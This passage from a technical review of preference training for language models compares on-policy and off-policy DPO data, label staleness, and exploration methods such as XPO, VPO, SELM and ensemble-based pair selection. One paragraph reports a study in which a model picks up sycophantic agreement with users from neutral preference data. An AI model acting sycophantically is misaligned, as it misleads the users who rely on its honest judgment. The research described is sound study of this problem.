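If the winning model uses bold headings in 90% of its answers and the losing model in 30%, guessing the winner from headings is right 80% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't weaken this shortcut. If the winners use more headings in mathematics and fewer in chat, the two effects may cancel on average, but each can still be exploited within its own subject.

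When either source can win, the shortcut is weaker. If the outside model wins a fraction $a$ of the pairs and people don't care about headings, the success rate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|(2a-1)(p_c - p_r)|$$

with $p_c$ now referring to the outside model and $p_r$ to the policy. With the same headings, a guess is right 65% of the time if the outside model wins three-quarters of the pairs, and 50% of the time if it wins half.

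Curci and colleagues also trained several small models on two versions of a preference dataset. In the original version, many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. In the other, two models from one family wrote the responses, and the larger model's answer was always marked as preferred. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost 0.1 points from the two-model data. Simple style markers, excluding length, were enough to distinguish preferred from rejected mathematics answers, and for one pair of models a classifier separated them perfectly.

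Replacing the two models with nine, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four trained models. But the results remained well below those from judged data, so the number of sources accounts for only part of the difference.

The same problem may explain why *3D-Properties* (2024) appears to contradict the mixing results. It reports that DPO worked best when both responses came from the policy, and that adding off-policy data made it worse. But in its off-policy condition, every winner was a solution supplied with the dataset and every loser came from Qwen1.5-7B, a relatively weak model, so the source of each response revealed its label. Comparing solutions may also have favoured on-policy data, as it did in Li and Khashabi's mathematics results.

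### From one round to several

The experiments by Li and Khashabi and by He and colleagues test how a mixed batch affects a policy in a single round of training with a fixed labeller. They don't collect another batch from the trained policy or retrain a reward model, so they can't show whether an early error would persist or disappear in later rounds.

Mixing could become more or less useful in later rounds. The study's on-policy responses came from the model before preference training, when its outputs were probably at their most varied. If later rounds make the policy narrower, outside responses will more often add variety that the policy no longer produces. But if the outside models stay the same while the policy improves, their responses will lose more often and become recognisable as the losing ones.

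For example, suppose an outside model and the policy start out equally good, and the policy then improves by two points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The outside model now wins only 12% of comparisons. If the two models' use of headings differs as much as before, guessing the winner from headings alone is right 73% of the time, up from 50% at the start. A developer could make headings less predictive by updating the pool of outside models, or by selecting pairs so that each source wins about half of them, though the second option over-represents the policy's poor answers.

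Splitting the labelling budget also leaves fewer labels for the policy's current responses. If half of a round's labels go to pairs that give no information about those responses, the remaining labels estimate the responses' value with about 41% more random error. That is a small drawback if the policy is stuck, but an unnecessary one if on-policy pairs were already informative.

### A sampling plan fixed before training

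Kim and colleagues, whose theory explained how on-policy sampling can improve its own coverage, also propose a hybrid that doesn't depend on good coverage at the start. In each round, half the pairs come from ordinary prompts and the current policy. The other half come from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that the developer computes before training, so the current models influence neither the prompts nor the responses in that half.

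The fixed distribution comes from *optimal design*, a branch of statistics that asks which measurements to take when every measurement costs money. A *G-optimal* design minimises the uncertainty of the worst-determined prediction. Kim and colleagues adapt this to comparisons in two steps:

1. For each prompt, find the mix of responses whose comparisons best determine the reward of even the least certain response.
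2. Choose how often to use each prompt, so that the worst uncertainty over all prompts and responses is small.

Write $\tilde\phi(x,y)$ for the features of a response minus their average under the design for that prompt, and $V$ for the covariance of the features under the design. Kim and colleagues prove that, with $d$ features, the design satisfies

$$\tilde\phi(x,y)^\top\, V^{-1}\, \tilde\phi(x,y) \le d^2$$

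for every prompt and response. The left-hand side is large when a response has an unusual combination of features that the design rarely varies, so the bound rules out serious blind spots.

In the A/B example, there is one feature and the design is half A and half B. Half of the design's pairs are informative whatever the policy does, so at least a quarter of all pairs are informative, compared with 2.4% from the unlucky policy alone. The design would do equally well if the reference policy gave B only 1% of the time, a case where using the reference policy as a partner helped very little.

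Two rounds are enough in theory. The designed half of the first batch makes the first estimate accurate enough everywhere that the resulting policy covers the optimal one well. The on-policy half of the second batch then improves the estimate on responses like those the optimal policy gives. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, each round needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $R$ is again the largest size allowed for the feature weights. This number no longer includes the coverage factor, which was $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, in the worst case with $R = 10$.

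Developers usually can't meet the conditions for this guarantee. They must know the relevant features and be able to obtain any response the design calls for, even one that no available model would write. The method also solves a separate optimisation problem for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid that. They did not include the hybrid in their language-model experiments. If the features don't distinguish vague requests from precise ones, the design won't necessarily test clarifying questions on both.

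A rough version is feasible for a behaviour a developer already suspects. For example, to find out whether people like opening apologies, the developer can take a broad set of prompts, have a model write each answer with and without an apology, and send both versions to labellers. This would not find a good kind of response that nobody had thought to test.

### Mixtures in practice

Apple reported in 2024 that it collected preferences on responses from a committee of models. This makes the pairs more informative where the models differ, but if they were all trained from the same starting model, they may share the behaviors that most need testing.

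Open-model developers have mostly mixed on-policy and off-policy data without collecting new data throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes combining existing off-policy datasets with one batch of on-policy responses generated before training, and cites Tulu 3 as an example. This costs less than continuous labelling, but the on-policy responses become outdated as the policy changes.

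The developers of Olmo 3 combined two kinds of off-policy pairs. For one kind, a GPT model ranked responses from a large pool. For the other, they paired a strong model's response with a weak model's and labelled the strong model's response the winner. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two kinds improved different skills and worked best together. The results of Curci and colleagues were less favourable to fixed pairs of models, and the difference may depend on which models write the responses and which model trains on them.

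When the Olmo team first replaced the models that wrote its responses with newer ones, results did not improve over those from the older dataset until the team chose pairs with a clearer difference in quality. In both kinds of pair, the preferred response also tended to be longer, so the team added a control for length, which made answers more concise but reduced performance somewhat.

Outside responses can also introduce unwanted habits that labellers have no reason to notice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from preference pairs on neutral subjects, including those used for Olmo 3. Adding responses from other models therefore replaces some of the policy's own biases with theirs.

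### Old pairs and stale labels

Keeping old labelled pairs mainly helps by preventing the model from forgetting skills, as an intermediate version of Llama 2 did with rhyming. Wolf and colleagues also got better results in their experiments when they kept the data from every round. Keeping old pairs doesn't make the next comparisons more varied, though.

However, old pairs preserve early mistakes as well as early corrections. In the unlucky A/B example, discarding the first labels would erase B's deficit, but the next on-policy pairs would include so few informative comparisons that the new estimate could easily be wrong too. Adding responses from another source would supply more informative pairs, so the early bad luck would matter little whether or not the developer kept the old labels.

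A reward model can still learn from a comparison of two old summaries after the policy changes, as long as people still prefer the same one. The pair may be less useful for DPO, which would adjust the probabilities of responses that the policy now rarely gives. This may be why the Llama 3 team used only its latest batches of preference data for DPO.

Labels become stale when people's standards or the annotation guidelines change. Suppose people prefer B to A in three of four comparisons for four rounds, and then new guidelines reverse the preference. If every round supplies the same number of informative pairs and the developer keeps them all, B has still won 65% of all comparisons after the first round under the new guidelines. Its share takes three more rounds to fall to 50%. If the policy now produces mostly B, few on-policy pairs would include A, and the correction would take even longer.

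*SVSR* (2026), a method for training models to check and correct their reasoning about images, keeps preference pairs in a buffer of limited size. Each update adds pairs generated by the current policy and a teacher model, and can remove pairs that are outdated or of little use. When guidelines change, a developer could relabel a sample of old pairs and drop only the kinds of pairs whose original labels people now disagree with. Removing pairs because of their age would discard many whose labels are still correct.

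## Can deliberate exploration or reweighting break the loop?

Mixing in outside responses only helps if another model happens to produce the kinds of responses the policy lacks. A developer can instead train the policy to try responses whose value is still unknown, or reweight old labels to suit the current policy. Exploration has strong theoretical support, but in the best-documented test of an exploration bonus on a language model, the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. Choosing pairs by measured uncertainty has saved many more labels, but so far only with simulated labellers. Reweighting serves a different purpose, and exact reweighting would reproduce the narrow data that exploration is meant to avoid.

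### Optimism as a change to the DPO loss

Most exploration methods rely on *optimism*, which means favouring responses that could be good given what is still unknown. An optimistic diner returns to a restaurant after one bad meal because it might still be excellent. The second visit provides either a good meal or more information about the restaurant. Passive exploration has no mechanism for prompting that second visit.

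Xie and colleagues add optimism to online DPO in a method called XPO, short for exploratory preference optimization. It works like this:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy.
2. Ask a labeller which is better, and add the pair to all the earlier ones.
3. Choose the next policy by minimising the DPO loss on every pair so far plus a bonus term.
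4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The quantity to minimise in step 3 is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Minimising the second sum lowers the probability of the responses that the reference policy gave. Probabilities add up to one, so other responses become more likely.

The link to optimism comes from the identity behind DPO, in which $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals a response's reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best KL-penalised value any policy could achieve on the prompt if the reward $r$ were correct. A policy that makes the reference responses unlikely therefore implies a reward under which much better responses are available. If labels keep contradicting that implied reward, the DPO loss grows and eventually outweighs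 the bonus.

In the two-response example where online DPO can stay stuck for exponentially many rounds, XPO escapes almost at once. Its bonus breaks the tie between the two candidate policies in favour of the one that gives the untried response, so the next pair almost certainly contains that response.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal objective using on the order of $C\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the rewards. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $C$ measures how well the best possible data source would cover all of them. In the two-response example, $C$ is at most 2, while the reference policy's coverage ratio at β = 0.01 is about 268,000. The theorem assumes realisability, Bradley-Terry labels and an exact solution to step 3. Xie and colleagues expect step 3 to get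 harder to solve as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

The omitted factors can be large. If rewards span five points, one of them multiplies the bound on the shortfall by about 22,000, and the number of labels by the square of that. This factor grows exponentially with the reward scale, which Xie and colleagues considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) has since introduced SE-POPO, an algorithm whose bound grows only polynomially with the reward scale. In experiments, SE-POPO matched existing methods and sometimes beat them, a much smaller improvement than the one in the theoretical bound.

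### Three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a model based on Llama 3 8B. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO with and without the bonus. Both versions kept the original reference policy throughout and used labels from a fixed preference model.

| | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | School mathematics, DPO | School mathematics, XPO |
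|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Round 1 | 23.3% | 22.1% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Round 2 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 23.2% | 72.1% | 75.5% |
| Round 3 | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 72.9% | 76.0% |

XPO trailed slightly after one round and led after three, as one might expect if exploration lowers scores at first and raises them later. But Xie and colleagues warn that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks, and XPO's final leads there were 2.0 and 2.3 points. They also didn't report whether XPO's responses were more varied, or whether it found any kind of response that plain DPO never tried. The higher scores are encouraging, but they aren't enough to conclude that exploration produced them.

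### The same bonus in VPO and SELM

Two other groups proposed nearly the same bonus in the same month. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) fit a reward model to the labels while adding a bonus for $J^*(r)$, the value that the best policy would achieve if $r$ were the true reward. When two reward functions fit the labels equally well, VPO picks the one with the higher $J^*(r)$.

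This needs one precaution. Adding ten points to every response raises $J^*$ without changing any predicted preference, so the bonus could grow for no reason. Cen and colleagues rule that out by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen *calibration policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The bonus then becomes

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

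so raising it means lowering the probability of the calibration policy's responses. With the sign reversed, VPO becomes pessimistic and holds the policy near those responses. That suits a fixed dataset, where no new label will ever correct a hopeful guess.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), use the bonus with a reference policy that changes every round. Cen and colleagues regard XPO and SELM as versions of VPO with different calibration policies.

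| Method | Whose responses the bonus makes less likely | Reference policy | Responses in each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | The reference policy's | Fixed | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy |
| VPO | The calibration policy's | Fixed | Both from the current policy |
| SELM | The previous round's policy's | Reset every round | Best and worst of one new response and two from an existing dataset |

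SELM pushes the policy away from its most recent behaviour. This may lead to more new behaviour than pushing it away from the original model, but resetting the reference also lets reward errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues report length-adjusted win rates 16.2 and 11.8 points above their two starting models. Much of the gain presumably comes from the DPO training itself, although SELM also beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons.

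### An unlucky response can get less help than expected

The bonus moves the policy away from the reference policy without measuring uncertainty. If the policy has already moved in the wrong direction, the bonus can push it further in that direction.

In the A/B example, the unlucky policy at β = 0.25 gives B once in 82 responses because B lost three of its first four comparisons with A. Suppose the eight reference responses collected so far were four of each type. XPO's bonus lowers the sum of their log-probabilities, and the easiest way to do that is to make B even rarer. With α = 0.01, B's share falls to about 1 in 200.

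Zhang and colleagues' gradient formula shows the same effect. The bonus pushes down each generated response in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, so it pushes hardest on responses that the policy has already made rarer. They interpret this as steering the policy towards responses with high implicit reward. That helps if the implicit reward is right, but for underrated responses it is too low.

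XPO would still recover in this example, because it pairs each new response with one from the reference policy, which makes half the pairs informative. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it lacks this protection. The bonus is most useful for a response that has never appeared in a pair, since no label counts against it yet.

The bonus also doesn't specify which texts should become more likely. Most texts that a reference policy never produces are worse than the ones it does produce, and some are dangerous. Because the bonus changes the policy itself, exploratory texts will appear wherever that policy is used. If a product's users supply the comparisons, they will read those texts.

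### Choosing the second response for what it could teach

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses separate policies for exploitation and exploration. The main policy makes the best use of the labels collected so far, and a second policy, the *enhancer*, only generates the other response in each pair. Since nobody has to deploy the enhancer, its responses can be poor as long as they are informative.

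The enhancer maximises its uncertainty relative to the main policy. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two policies' average features, that uncertainty is

$$\Gamma = c\,\sqrt{\delta^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ adds up how much each feature has differed within past pairs. If both responses in every past pair opened with an apology, $\Sigma$ is tiny in that direction, and an enhancer that leaves out the apology gets a large $\Gamma$. Once labellers have judged many pairs in which only one response apologises, $\Sigma$ grows and the enhancer moves on. A second rule requires β times the KL divergence between the two policies to be no more than $\Gamma$, so the enhancer can stray further when there is more to learn.

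For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, Xiong and colleagues prove that this reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, again leaving out factors that depend on the reward scale. The guarantee doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage or on a diverse initial dataset. If a developer has such a dataset, Xiong and colleagues recommend skipping the enhancer and taking the second response from the reference policy, as XPO does.

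There is no formula for computing $\Gamma$ with neural networks. Xiong and colleagues say that developers usually have to use heuristics, so the quality of the exploration depends on the heuristic.

### Does pairing the best with the worst explore?

Dong and colleagues start from the same theory but replace $\Gamma$ with a procedure that takes little compute. For each prompt, they sample eight responses from the policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A reward model ranks the responses, and the best and worst form the pair. They reason that this makes the two responses very different while keeping both near the policy. The KL divergence between best-of-eight sampling and the policy is at most about 1.2.

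Whether this is exploration depends on who labels the pair. With the unlucky policy, a set of eight responses contains both types 9.3% of the time. The reward model then ranks B last, so the chosen pair compares A with B. Random pairs compare A with B only 2.4% of the time, so an outside labeller would see almost four times as many informative pairs with this method. But Dong and colleagues take the label from the same reward model, which would prefer A in every such comparison, and training would reinforce the original mistake.

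Even with outside labels, the rule looks for differences in features that the reward model already gives weight to, so it does nothing to vary the others. A pair on which the model is confident also provides little information when the model is right. If two responses really are four points apart, the labeller agrees with the model 98% of the time, and the label carries about a fourteenth of the information of one on an evenly matched pair.

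Small biases also grow under this rule. Dong and colleagues measured a score-length correlation of 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for another open one. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average length gap between the best and worst of eight responses is about 2.5 times the gap between the winner and loser of a random pair. Dong and colleagues saw a significant length bias in early iterative runs and experimented with a length penalty in response.

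Xie and colleagues used the same starting model and prompts as Dong and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared. Xie and colleagues' plain iterative DPO, with two random responses per prompt, reached 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 24.9% on Arena-Hard. In the same evaluation, Dong and colleagues' final model reached 31.7% and 23.1%. It's hard to see a clear gain from generating four times as much text, since the score was higher on one benchmark and lower on the other.

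### Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models

A more faithful stand-in for $\Gamma$ is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same labels from different starting points. The models agree where the labels determine the answer and tend to differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues tried this with three models in 2017 and got mixed results. Dwaracherla and colleagues revived the approach for language models in 2024. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 work greatly improved the reward model but kept the policy fixed.

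Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, update both. They attach 100 small networks to one reward model, each combining a fixed random part with a trained part. The random parts keep the networks apart until labels pull them together. For each prompt, the method then does the following:

1. Sample 16 responses from the current policy.
2. For every possible pair, have each of the 100 networks predict the probability that the first response wins.
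3. Send the labeller the pair on which those predictions vary most.
4. After 64 labels, update the reward model, the ensemble and the policy.

In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral."

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labeller. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 labels on responses from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times.

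Exploratory pair selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The full method also updated the policy continuously and added a small positive constant to each training signal, without which online runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random when the rest of the method stayed the same. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending two fitted curves, and a million labels is five times the number of training prompts.

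Because all 16 candidates come from the current policy, selection can make much better use of the variety that policy still has, but it can't replace variety that has been lost. Sets of 16 samples from the unlucky policy include both types 18% of the time, over seven times the rate for random pairs. After only four informative labels, the networks would probably still disagree about B, so the method would often pick a pair with one of each. But if B was rare to begin with and bad luck has cut it to 1 in 8,000, only about one prompt in 500 would have both types among its candidates.

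The uncertainty estimate has a similar limit because it comes from the same narrow data. All 100 networks use the same internal features, which only the main reward model's training can change. If those features don't separate vague requests from precise ones, the networks can all assign the same wrong value to clarifying questions. The estimated uncertainty will then be low, and the method won't request labels for them.

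Practical constraints could also shrink the saving. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 updates, and each update has to wait for the labels before it, but the commercial contracts that Lambert describes deliver labels weekly. Human labellers may also judge the most disputed pairs more slowly or less consistently, whereas the simulated labeller was equally fast on every pair. The simulated labeller also scored the final policies, so policies that matched its biases would have scored higher.

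### Giving old pairs new weights

Reweighting requires no new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from a reward model that can't represent the true preferences everywhere. However many labels it trains on, the fit that is best for the starting policy's responses may not be best for later responses.

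They correct for it with *importance weighting*, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each old pair's loss is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\pi_k(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_k(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi_k$ is the current one. A pair that the current policy is twice as likely to produce counts twice. Ackermann and colleagues train the policy for a while, refit the reward model with new weights, move the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, and repeat.

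In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model, this took the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while standard training stalled. The initial policy was broad enough that its samples already covered the good region.

In the language model experiments, they used a gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the results. For a 1-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6% after three stages, averaged over three seeds. A 1.5-billion-parameter chat model improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%. The extra fitting lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

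The weights probably contributed little to this. Exact weights for whole responses vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the fit, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. They therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. No pair could then have a weight above 1.003, and even a pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely kept a weight of about 0.95.

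A single-seed ablation suggests that most of the gain came instead from moving the KL reference. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference without changing the reward model raised that to 67.5%. Lowering β alone did not match this. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The extra few points could come from the weights or just from refitting the reward model. The ablation doesn't include a run that refits with equal weights, which would have separated the two effects.

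In the A/B example, half the pairs from the reference policy compare A with B. Exact weights matching the unlucky policy would cut those pairs to 2.4% of the total weight, the same share they would have in fresh on-policy data. Each of those pairs would get the same weight, so B's record would still be one win in four. Importance weighting fits the reward model more closely to the responses the policy now favors, instead of broadening coverage. That can help a policy that is moving in the right direction, but it gives a policy that has abandoned a good response no reason to return to it. Ackermann and colleagues also measured slightly less variety, with 20 answers to a prompt falling into 11.3 groups of similar meaning after three stages, compared with 11.9 under standard training.

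Reweighting old preference pairs cannot provide labels for responses that never appeared in them. The reweighting formula is valid in principle because a language model gives every text some probability, but a finite dataset contains only the texts that someone sampled. Reweighting also requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each response, which a developer may not have if people or other companies' models wrote the responses.
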